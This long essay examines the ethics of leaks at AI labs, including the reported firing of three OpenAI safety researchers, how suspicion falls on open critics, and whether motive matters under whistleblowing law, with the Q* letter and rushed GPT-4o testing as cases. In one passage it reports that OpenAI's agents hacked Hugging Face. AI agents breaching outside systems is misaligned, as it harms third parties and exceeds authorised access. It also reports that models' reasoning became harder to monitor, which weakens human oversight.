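Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff it was investigating the leak. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's security team questioned several people and asked three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of giving an outside safety researcher information about the designs of OpenAI's models.

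Balesni says the investigators identified that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and suspected him of passing the information to the press. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. He had good reason to be in touch with OpenAI's staff, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had hired him to help investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July. On the phones, security officers saw that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

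All three had openly criticized the company or the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

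Balesni had helped write a proposal for AI labs to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, quotes him as saying that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this and calls the dismissals "pretextual". He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

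OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes the company's objection less clear.

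On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they were not the source for The Information's article and don't know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is some reason to believe their denial, but not proof, because a person who wanted such limits could also have hoped that publicity would bring them about.

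OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

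OpenAI's statement doesn't mention The Information or accuse the three of being its source. A leak investigation can easily turn up other violations, so the three could have broken rules without being responsible for the leak. OpenAI could also have used minor violations as an excuse to fire critics. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private, and wonders whether it said so little because the specific reason it gave Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 had made it look worse. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for their criticism would have strong incentives to deny it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled.

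A second leak made things worse for the three researchers. Unnamed people told the Journal that OpenAI had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, which is how the public learned of the dismissals. The researchers say they did not tell the press and would much rather have stayed out of the spotlight. The leakers spread an unproven accusation before the researchers had given their side.

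### How suspicion falls on open critics

Suppose 12 people at a lab knew a fact that appeared in the press, and one of them leaked it. Three of the 12 openly criticize the lab, and an investigator thinks each critic is five times as likely to have leaked as each of the other nine. If each critic has a weight of 5 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the weights total 24 (3 × 5 + 9 × 1). Each critic then gets 5/24 of the suspicion, or about 21%, and the three together get 62.5%. The table compares this with other invented cases.

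| Who knew the fact | Each critic | All critics together | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people, 3 critics, all equally suspect | 8.3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 12 people, 3 critics, each five times as suspect | 20.8% | 62.5% | 4.2% |
| 12 people, 1 critic, five times as suspect | 31.3% | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| 6 people, 3 critics, each five times as suspect | 27.8% | 83.3% | 5.6% |

If a leaker has never criticized the lab, colleagues who have will draw much of the suspicion, and the leaker's own share falls from 8.3% to 4.2%. An anonymous leak can therefore shift risk from a person who kept quiet at work onto people who dissented openly.

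The investigator would be unwise to fire all three critics. Only one person leaked, so at least two of the three are innocent. The chance that all three are innocent is 37.5% if the investigator is right about critics, and 75% if critics are no more likely to leak than anyone else.

The investigator's assumption that critics are more likely to leak may be wrong. Critics may have a stronger motive, but people who can complain openly have less need to leak, and someone planning a leak might avoid voicing criticism. Investigators may also remember past leakers who had criticized their employer and forget the many critics who never leaked.

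In the third row, only one of the 12 criticizes the lab. That person draws 31% of the suspicion, 1.5 times as much as each critic does in a group of three. Staff who see this have a reason to keep quiet, which leaves the remaining critics more exposed.

None of these numbers describes the Astra case. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people could have told a reporter about recurrent depth, or how the investigators chose whom to question.

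### Who wrongs the person who gets the blame?

Suppose one of the nine quiet employees was the leaker, and managers fire a critic for the leak. On one view, only the managers have wronged the critic, because they chose to punish someone without proof when they could have left the case unsolved. Courts sometimes reason similarly when they hold that one person's free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation from someone else's earlier act.

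This view avoids a perverse result. If a leak were wrong whenever an employer would punish innocent people for it, an employer could make every leak wrong by threatening to punish whole teams, and employees would have the strongest duty to keep secrets at the companies that treated them worst.

But the leaker can also be to blame, even when managers are fully to blame. If the leaker copied the file from a colleague's unlocked computer and managers then fired the colleague, the leaker has wronged that colleague. In a less extreme case, the leaker might send a reporter the story the day after a colleague objected to the same design in a meeting, and repeat the colleague's phrases. A leaker who is simply one of the 12 has done nothing of this kind.

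People can only be expected to prevent harm they could have foreseen. A leaker who knows that managers distrust three colleagues who have openly criticized the company should count the risk to those colleagues as a reason not to leak. Exposing a serious danger to the public may justify that risk, but revealing a launch date early does not. The leaker can accept this and still hold the managers responsible for any injustice they commit.

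Foreseeing that critics will be suspected is different from relying on it. Someone who leaks because the critics will take the blame is using them as cover. The critics may have accepted the risk of annoying their managers, but they never agreed to be suspected of another person's leak, and the leaker can't ask their permission without revealing the plan.

The leaker can usually do something to protect colleagues, such as asking the reporter to leave out details that only a few people knew, or to rely on a document that hundreds of people could open. If 40 people knew the fact in the example instead of 12, each of the three critics would draw about 10% of the suspicion instead of 21%. Waiting until more people know has the same effect, but may be too slow if the danger is urgent. A complaint to a regulator may protect colleagues better than a news story, because managers may never learn of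 it.

A leaker who knows that colleagues are already working on the problem should also consider whether publicity would help or wreck their efforts. The three researchers wanted companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and they say the article set this work back. The source may not have known about the effort or may have thought it hopeless.

### Must the leaker come forward?

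Once managers have punished someone else for a leak, the leaker can correct the managers' mistake by confessing. Only the leaker chose to risk being caught. The leaker should therefore confess if doing so would probably get the colleague's job back and the leaker would face nothing worse than losing their own. The reporter's promise of confidentiality doesn't prevent this, because it protects the source, who is free to waive it.

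The duty to confess is weaker if the leaker would suffer much more than the colleague. A foreign employee who would have to leave the country, or a source who would face prison, can reasonably stay silent if the colleague faces only a formal warning. Their silence is much harder to defend if the colleague faces prison.

The leaker might also argue that the managers caused the injustice and should put it right. They should, but unlike the leaker, they may not know that they have the wrong person.

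A leaker loses the main reason to confess if confessing would not help the colleague. In the OpenAI case, a confession would clear the three dismissed employees of one suspicion, but OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The confession wouldn't establish whether Korbak's messages to METR broke a rule, or settle the dispute over the email that Wang opened. OpenAI might uphold all three dismissals and fire the source too. The source also can't be sure that the leak led to the dismissals, since OpenAI has never publicly said so.

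A confession could still do the three some good. They complain in their letter of rumors about a "board-level memo" that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them, so they had no chance to respond. People looking for work at one of the few other labs have reason to want their names cleared, even if they never return to OpenAI. This benefit alone probably doesn't oblige the source to give up a career, but it does justify helping in ways that require less sacrifice.

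For example, the source could allow the reporter to say publicly that the people under suspicion were not involved. In the example with 12 people, clearing the three critics would raise the suspicion on each of the other nine from about 4% to 11%. That would harm eight innocent people as well as the leaker. News organizations also have a good reason to refuse, because if they regularly cleared innocent suspects, their silence about the next suspect would look like confirmation. It may be safer for the source to leave a signed statement with a lawyer, to be used if a colleague sues or faces prosecution.

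Even a leaker who has no duty to confess must not make things worse for colleagues under suspicion. Joining in speculation about a colleague does this, because it helps to get that colleague punished. Lying to hide one's own part, as Peer Jacob Svenkerud did at Norway's national lottery, leaves the other suspects roughly where they were.

### Effects on the people who remain

The clearest evidence that people at OpenAI now speak less freely comes from the three. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues say they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also in a dispute with the company, and nobody can check what anonymous colleagues told him. Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would legal advice or not knowing what happened. The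 fear Korbak describes is also a reaction to the dismissals, not directly to the leak.

Leaks may also lead companies to let fewer employees see sensitive information, although there is no evidence that this happened after the Astra report. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier tightened access, which made it harder for teams to work together. One person said that "you either had everything or nothing". But OpenAI was trying to keep its secrets from spies and competitors, so the episode doesn't show that press leaks lead to such restrictions. If the Astra leak did cause further restrictions, fewer people would know each secret, and any critic among them would draw more suspicion after the next leak.

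There is better evidence that fear of leaks limits what outside evaluators can see. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but told employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. At OpenAI, some of the caution came before the Astra report. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, had already wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. The dismissals had not ended the collaboration, but they may have made the employees who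 work with evaluators more cautious.

Defenders of leaking can reply that secrecy and harsh investigations cause most of this damage. Astra launched in the same week as the leak, and TNW reported at the time that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI itself calls this problem a research priority. If the company had explained recurrent depth earlier, the leaker might have had nothing to reveal. When employees see security officers ask for colleagues' personal phones, and managers fire those colleagues without written reasons, they are likely to fear their employer more than whoever spoke to a reporter.

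The invented example partly supports this reply. The investigator, not the leaker, made the assumption about critics that raises their share of the suspicion from 25% to 62.5%. But even an unprejudiced investigator would have to suspect all 12 people, 11 of whom are innocent.

A lab also has good reason to investigate leaks, since an employee who sends a model's design to a reporter could send it to a competitor or a foreign government. It can investigate without treating criticism as evidence of guilt. Before dismissing anyone, it can put the specific allegations in writing, give the employee time to answer them, and leave the decision to someone the employee has not criticized. According to the three researchers, OpenAI gave them no written explanation.

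## Does a self-interested motive make a disclosure wrong?

Some people leak to get a colleague fired. Suppose an AI lab promised to run ten safety tests on a model before releasing it, and the manager in charge ran only seven. An employee who wants that manager's job copies the test log and complains to the board, which does nothing. The employee then gives the log to a reporter, who agrees not to name the employee. The log is genuine and the story is accurate, but the employee cares little about safety and mainly hopes the company will fire the manager.

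People who disagree about whether the employee did wrong may be answering different questions. They could be asking whether it was right to disclose the log, whether the employee deserves praise, or whether readers should believe the story.

The disclosure itself looks right. The public had good reason to learn that the lab broke its promise, and the log would be just as informative if it came from someone sincerely worried about the model. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that a person who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether they act from duty or in the hope of being paid.

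Mill added in a footnote that the rescuer's intention does matter, because someone who pulls an enemy out of the water to torture him does something quite different. An ambitious employee could likewise do wrong by deleting a note in the log that shows the chief executive ordered the cut, so that the manager takes all the blame. The disclosure would then mislead readers and wrong the manager. It would be no better if a well-meaning employee had deleted the note.

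The employee probably doesn't deserve much praise. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant thought the act had no moral worth. A rough way to judge the employee's motive is to ask whether they would have reported the missing tests if a friend had been in charge. If not, colleagues have little reason to admire the employee's concern for safety, though they may still be glad someone spoke up.

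A person's motive partly determines whether to believe their story, because someone who wants a rival gone has a reason to exaggerate or lie. But that person also has a reason to read the rival's test logs when nobody else does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that managers skipped tests in 20 of 100 projects. Ambitious rivals report 90% of those cases and make false accusations in 10% of the other 80. They produce 18 true reports and 8 false ones, so 69% of their reports are true. Employees with nothing to gain report only 30% of the real cases and make false accusations in 2% of the others. They produce 6 true reports and an average of 1.6 false ones, so 79% are true. Readers should trust the disinterested employees somewhat more, but a regulator who listened only to them would miss 14 of the 20 cases.

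With a genuine log, the difference matters much less, since anyone can count the tests.

### Must a whistleblower mean well?

Some older accounts of whistleblowing require a good motive. In his 1982 textbook *Business Ethics*, the philosopher Norman Bowie made an appropriate moral motive one of the conditions for justified whistleblowing. Richard De George, writing at about the same time, left motive out. His conditions concern the seriousness of the harm, the use of internal channels, the evidence, and the chance that going public will help.

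Rahul Sagar's requirement for people who disclose state secrets is stricter than Bowie's. As Forrester summarizes it, they must act in good faith, which rules out acting from partisanship, revenge, or even moral or political conviction. The ambitious employee would not meet this requirement, and neither would a researcher who discloses skipped tests because they believe building such models is immoral. Many people who work on AI safety have strong views about what labs should do, so few of them would count as disinterested.

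The best argument for caring about motive is that self-interest can distort people's judgment even when they don't lie. The employee may sincerely think the three missing tests were vital, while an engineer with no stake in the promotion would say they duplicated other tests. If outsiders can't tell who is right, they have to rely on the source's judgment, so it helps to know what might have biased it. People might also start using leaks as weapons in office politics if they could do so without blame.

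But other conditions already deal with most of these problems. An employee who leaks something trivial to hurt a rival has broken a confidence without a good enough reason, whatever the motive. If the disclosure is true and serious, and the employee has already raised the matter with the board, it is hard to see why the public should not have been told just because the employee wanted a promotion.

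Forrester adds that if critics can always turn the argument to the whistleblower's personality, the whistleblower can never win. Sagar (2013) comes closer to her position in *Creaky Leviathan*, an essay about government leaks. It suggests celebrating disclosures that reveal serious moral or legal wrongdoing, and criticizing or even punishing those that reveal secrets but no such wrongdoing. In these examples, the judgment depends on what the disclosure reveals. His exception for gross wrongdoing also suggests that motive matters most in his account when people can't agree on whether there was any wrongdoing.

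Anonymity is a bigger problem for people who think a disclosure is right only if the source means well than for people who judge it by its value to the public. Under the first view, readers of an anonymous story can't tell whether the disclosure was right. The reporter can ask about motive, but an employee who leaked out of ambition will cite safety, and may even believe that was the reason. Readers who had approved of the leak for years would have to change their minds if a memoir revealed that the source was after a colleague's job.

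Someone who asks only whether the public needed the information can start by reading the log. Hidden motives still matter, because the source may have lied or chosen which facts to reveal. For example, the employee might expose the manager's missing tests but keep quiet about a friend's team that skipped just as many. Readers would then blame one careless manager for a lab-wide problem. A reporter can guard against this without knowing the source's motive by asking to see other teams' logs.

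### How the law treats motive

European human rights law still takes motive into account. *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) concerned Iacob Guja, an official whom the Prosecutor General's Office dismissed after he gave a newspaper two letters. The letters suggested that a deputy speaker of parliament was pressuring prosecutors on behalf of four police officers facing criminal charges. The European Court of Human Rights called motive a "determinant factor" and said that a personal grievance or the hope of gain "would not justify a particularly strong level of protection".

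The Moldovan government claimed that Guja wanted to embarrass people, and pointed out that he had not told the national courts he was fighting corruption. The judges thought this omission proved little, since he may have been concentrating on the reasons his employer gave for dismissing him. They found no sign of a grievance or a wish for personal advantage, and ruled in his favor. The court does examine motive, but because it found no selfish one here, the case doesn't establish how much protection a selfish whistleblower would lose.

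The European Court of Human Rights uses "good faith" to cover both honest belief and acceptable motives, but a person can have one without the other. Its judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) cites an earlier case in which a person relied on mere rumor and so had not acted in good faith. It also repeats that judges should look for personal grievances and ulterior motives. The ambitious employee in the example has excellent grounds for believing the log, but would have a poor answer if asked about ulterior motives.

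Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, disclosed 14 tax returns of multinational companies. Luxembourg's courts convicted him, and the European court held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The judgment kept the motive test from *Guja* and refined other parts of the assessment. The public interest is strongest when a disclosure reveals something illegal, weaker when it reveals conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still when it only contributes to a debate about whether the public is being harmed. Judges must also weigh all the harm a disclosure may cause, including harm to people other than the employer.

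An employee who showed that a lab broke a legal duty to test would be in the top category. One who revealed that managers had chosen a shorter but lawful testing schedule might be in the second or third, depending on how bad the choice was.

The court also treats how people disclose as evidence of their motives. It has given whistleblowers credit for trying to fix the problem inside the company, or for not going straight to the media. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary by the court's registry last updated in February 2026, still lists good faith among the court's six criteria.

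The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, by contrast, protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and covered by the directive. According to its preamble, their motives are irrelevant to whether they should be protected. In Halet's case, a German whistleblower organization pointed out this difference to the court and urged it to avoid a conflict with the directive, but the court kept its own test.

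Section 18 of Britain's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* deleted the words "in good faith" from the rules on protected disclosures. According to the government's notes on the Act, a claim used to fail if a tribunal found that the worker's main reason for speaking was an ulterior one. Bad faith no longer defeats a claim, but a tribunal can reduce the worker's compensation for it by up to 25%.

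Motive can still decide a British case if the worker went to the press, because the law protects disclosures to journalists and most other outsiders only if the worker did not act for personal gain. Rewards provided by statute don't count as personal gain. If the ambitious employee worked at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, the complaint to the board could be protected. The leak to the reporter might not be, depending on whether a tribunal regarded a hoped-for promotion as personal gain.

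US securities law goes furthest in the other direction, because it pays people to report. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. They can apply anonymously through a lawyer, and they don't have to show any motive besides money. If a lab told investors that it had run tests it had skipped, an employee who reported this might qualify.

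The awards under these laws show that lawmakers can appeal to self-interest without giving up on accuracy, since the employee receives nothing unless the authorities can use the information to win a case. But the laws don't settle whether selfish whistleblowers act rightly, because a legislature might protect or pay them just because it wants the information.

### What an AI insider may stand to gain

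An employee of an AI lab might want things besides a promotion. The questions in this table would help a reporter or regulator find out how an interest may have affected a disclosure.

| Interest | Possible effect on the disclosure | Question for the source |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the lab | Talks up new models and keeps quiet about failed tests | What do you own, and when can you sell it? |
| A dispute between teams | Blames one team for a failure they shared | Did your own team skip any tests? |
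| A job at a competing lab | Makes the old employer look careless | Do you have an offer, or are you looking for one? |
| Policy aims | Leaves out facts that weaken the case for a law or a pause | What would someone who disagrees with you point to? |
| Reputation | Exaggerates how much the source knew or did | Who else saw this happen? |
| A bet on a release date | Spreads a rumor to move the odds | Have you or anyone close to you bet on this? |

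A personal interest should reduce trust only in claims that serve it. An employee with valuable shares who reports that a model failed a test is risking their own money, which makes the report more believable. The same shares are a reason for doubt if the employee reports that a secret model is far ahead of competitors' models. A job offer from a competitor would reverse both judgments, or at least make them less clear.

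Studies of government suggest that leakers often have motives unrelated to wrongdoing. David Pozen's article on leaks of classified information, *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), draws on a list by the political scientist Stephen Hess. Besides whistleblowing, Hess listed leaks meant to make the leaker feel important, win a reporter's goodwill, help or hurt a policy, settle a grudge, or test the public's reaction to a plan. One leak can have several of these motives. Hess guessed that vanity was the most common, while other accounts put more weight on policy disputes. Pozen thinks the vast majority of people who leak classified information have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. Their motives are a reason to check their claims, but a document leaked out of vanity may still be genuine.

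### Betting on confidential information

In early 2026, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, says that OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the details of the trades. A spokesperson said that company policy forbids employees to use such information for personal gain.

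People outside AI also face the temptation to profit from inside information. The prediction market Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*).

Someone who uses inside information to bet on a release date is misusing it, not blowing the whistle, because they don't tell a regulator, a reporter or anyone else who could act on a danger. Their profit depends on other people not knowing what they know, and it comes from whoever took the other side of the bet.

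A large bet on an October release may move the odds and tip off observers. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1966 that insider trading similarly makes share prices more accurate. But a change in the odds comes with no document to examine or source to question, and it rarely concerns anything the public needs to know. Even if people could bet on whether a lab had skipped its safety tests, a rising price wouldn't show which tests it had skipped or give a regulator grounds to order the lab to run them.

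Suppose an employee at a publicly traded lab bets that its shares will fall and then leaks the log of missing tests. The leak could still serve the public, although the trade would probably be illegal, so the two should be judged separately. The trade also creates a worse incentive than a securities whistleblower award, which is paid only after the authorities have established a violation. The trader profits as soon as the price drops, even if the claim later turns out to be false.

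### When the leaders are the source

An organization's leaders, like employees acting against its wishes, use anonymous disclosures to get what they want. Pozen gives the fullest account of how leaders do this in government.

Presidents regularly condemn leaks, but in the 96 years to 2013 the US government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media. It rarely used milder punishments either. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and convict. Pozen thinks senior officials also tolerate many leaks because leaking is useful to them. In a survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press.

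Planted leaks are especially useful to a president. One White House official told Pozen that every significant national security announcement came with "a structured layout of how we will do the leaking". Pozen's main example is a series of stories in which unnamed officials described the CIA's secret drone program in Yemen. He assumes for the sake of argument that the White House approved these disclosures. They would have let it explain the program to Americans and stress that Yemen had consented, without an official announcement that might have embarrassed Yemen's leaders and made it harder to refuse requests for records.

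Many disclosures fall between plants and leaks, and Pozen calls them "pleaks". For example, a cabinet secretary may tell a reporter about a policy without asking the president, reasonably expecting the president not to mind. Punishing the secretary could start a fight inside the government, and investigators may not be able to tell how much permission the secretary had.

Pozen argues that plants, the leaks that the White House secretly authorizes, work only if some real leaks go unpunished. If the government punished every unauthorized disclosure, observers would conclude that the unpunished ones had come from the White House, and presidents could no longer deny being behind a story.

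Sagar's comment on the article accepts the account of plants and pleaks but doubts that leaders deliberately spare people who leak without any permission. He points out that informed observers can often identify a source by asking whose interests a disclosure serves. Senator John McCain and others reasoned this way when they concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories, so tolerating other leaks may have provided little cover. Sagar thinks practical and political obstacles better explain why leakers go unpunished. If prosecutors demanded records from American reporters after every leak, leakers would go to publishers abroad, and presidents who crack down face an outcry from the press.

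Asking who benefits from a leak helps identify possible leakers, but it is a poor way to prove who did it. A story about missing safety tests benefits the ambitious employee, but also competing labs, campaigners for regulation, and anyone else who dislikes the manager.

Pozen's account fits AI labs only in part. Lab leaders have similar reasons to use plants, since a chief executive may want to see how investors or legislators react to an idea before committing to it. Pleaks are likely too, for example when a research director describes a project to a reporter and assumes that nobody senior will object. But Pozen's evidence all comes from the federal government, so it doesn't establish how common plants and pleaks are among lab executives.

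Labs also have less reason to tolerate leaks by their staff. A prosecutor has to prove a crime in court, while most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without proving anything. OpenAI's dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and the three safety researchers, all accused of mishandling information, look stricter than anything Pozen describes. But outsiders don't know how many other leaks the company ignored. If a lab punished every unauthorized leak it could trace, Pozen's argument would give readers more reason to suspect that the remaining unnamed sources had permission to talk.

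Executives can usually disclose their own company's secrets lawfully, so planting a story anonymously need not break any rule, though planting a false one could be fraud if it misleads investors. The moral objection is that an executive who plants a flattering story with the chief executive's approval has no retaliation to fear, and so lacks the excuse employees have for hiding their names.

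## How should selective leaks about breakthroughs and rushed testing be judged?

A selective leak reveals true information but leaves out facts needed to interpret it correctly. An executive who wants to plant a flattering story can often do so by choosing which true facts to release, and an employee who wants a lab to look reckless can do the same.

Suppose a tester tells a reporter that a new model gave dangerous instructions in 12 of 200 trials. The figure is accurate, but the lab's current model, which millions of people already use, did so in 30 of 200. Without that comparison, readers will think the lab is about to make things worse when the new model is an improvement. The tester might also leave out a later recheck, in which colleagues found that the grading software had misjudged eight of the 12 answers, or the opinion of a biologist on the team that the other four contained nothing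 beyond a standard textbook.

Leaving out facts can also hide a danger. If the current model had failed only twice, 12 failures would be a sixfold increase. An executive who leaked only that "94% of answers were safe" would then mislead readers, even though the figure was true.

A selective leak can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a lab runs 40 independent safety tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The employee who ran the test that raised it may know nothing about the other 39, and could sincerely give a reporter a genuine record of a failure. Readers need to know how many tests the lab ran to judge how much weight to give the record.

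### Frightening and impressive at once

A leak about an AI breakthrough can promote the lab as well as raise alarm, because a capability that frightens people usually impresses them too. If a car company's employees leaked that its brakes fail, the news wouldn't attract buyers. But a report that researchers fear their own model gives regulators reason to worry and also suggests to investors and job applicants that the lab may be ahead. The source may have wanted only one of these effects, but can't prevent the other.

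Labs and their staff encourage this reading when they hint at secret progress. In January 2025, some AI fans took OpenAI employees' teasers as a sign that the company had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) reported that a post by an AI writer fueled the rumors. Sam Altman had written that month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he then told his followers to lower their expectations.

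Named people can mislead in the same way. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) describes how Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing answers on the internet, and Weil deleted the post. Mathematicians could correct him quickly because he had made a specific claim about a public list of problems. If an unnamed employee had instead told a reporter that GPT-5's mathematical ability was alarming the staff, the same mistake would have sounded like a warning, and outsiders would have had no specific claim to check.

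### The letter about Q*

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and said little about its reasons. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to quit. On 22 November, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The letter was one of several grievances behind the firing, according to the article. The discovery involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some employees thought might be a step toward AGI.

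Reuters relied on two unnamed people. One of them said Q* could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students, which had made researchers very optimistic about it. Reuters told readers that it had not seen the letter, that the people who wrote it had not replied to its questions, and that it could not verify what Q* could do.

That detail is hard to interpret without a comparison. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already reported that the model scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems. The excitement about Q* must have concerned how it solved the problems or how fast it was improving, and Reuters' sources explained neither. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* points out that OpenAI had published two papers on teaching models to solve such problems, so some of the missing context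 was public.

In a separate account, two company insiders who knew the project told The Atlantic that Q* was real, but they doubted it was a breakthrough that should cause existential dread. The AI critic Gary Marcus was also skeptical, but he added that no one could settle the question by looking at how OpenAI's existing products performed, because nobody could have turned such a discovery into a product within a few months.

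The Verge had an unnamed source of its own, who denied that any such letter had reached the board and said that research progress played no part in the firing (quoted in Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*). Two unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). Counting the sources on each side doesn't help much, because readers can't tell whether any of them had independent knowledge.

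OpenAI publicly disputed what Mira Murati, a senior executive, had confirmed, but not the existence of Q*. Reuters had reported that Murati acknowledged the letter in a message to staff. According to The Verge's *A recent openai breakthrough on the path to agi* (2023), a spokesperson answered that Murati had told employees what the media were reporting without commenting on its accuracy. When The Verge later asked Altman about the project, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to discuss it, which The Decoder took as indirect confirmation.

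The project did turn out to be real and important, and the researchers' optimism was justified. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly Q*. This time it cited internal documentation as well as a person, in a passage Siegler quotes in *'Strawberry' Fields of Research*. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models from that work, which spend longer working through a problem before answering (Reuters, *OpenAI launches new AI models with ‘advanced reasoning abilities’*, 2024). Other labs soon built similar models.

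The explanation for the firing has held up much less well. According to OpenAI's published summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the company, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A company's summary of its own investigation deserves some caution, but the directors have since given similar accounts.

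Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto report in The Verge that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, and said no single act had caused the firing. McCauley said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). In recorded testimony, Murati also complained that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

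The concerns about safety and trust overlapped somewhat. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* summarizes a book's account of the firing, in which Altman claimed that a company lawyer had said a ChatGPT product needed no safety review, and the lawyer denied saying so. A director could reasonably regard that as both a safety problem and an honesty problem, though it is far less serious than a discovery that threatens humanity.

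It remains unclear whether any researchers sent the letter. The success of the reasoning models doesn't make it more likely that the board fired Altman over Q*, though readers can easily infer one claim from the other because both appeared in the same story.

### Two reports of compressed testing

Reports about rushed testing are usually easier to judge than reports about breakthroughs, because people can count the days spent on tests. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the launch that May. Unnamed employees said leaders had set the launch date and planned a party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one told the newspaper. Another unnamed person, from the team responsible for the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them but the schedule had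 been tight. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The people quoted agreed that testing took a week but disagreed about whether that was long enough. OpenAI's public statements don't settle the disagreement. In a 2024 letter to Altman, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited the company's 2022 statement that analyzing risks before deployment was its standard practice. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 to test models before releasing them. Neither statement set a minimum number of days, so a one-week test might be inadequate without contradicting either.

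OpenAI published its results in August 2024, rating GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" in the other categories. Its rules allowed it to release a model rated medium. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had been given only nine days, and that an analysis after the launch had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The public record doesn't explain how that finding fits with the published rating.

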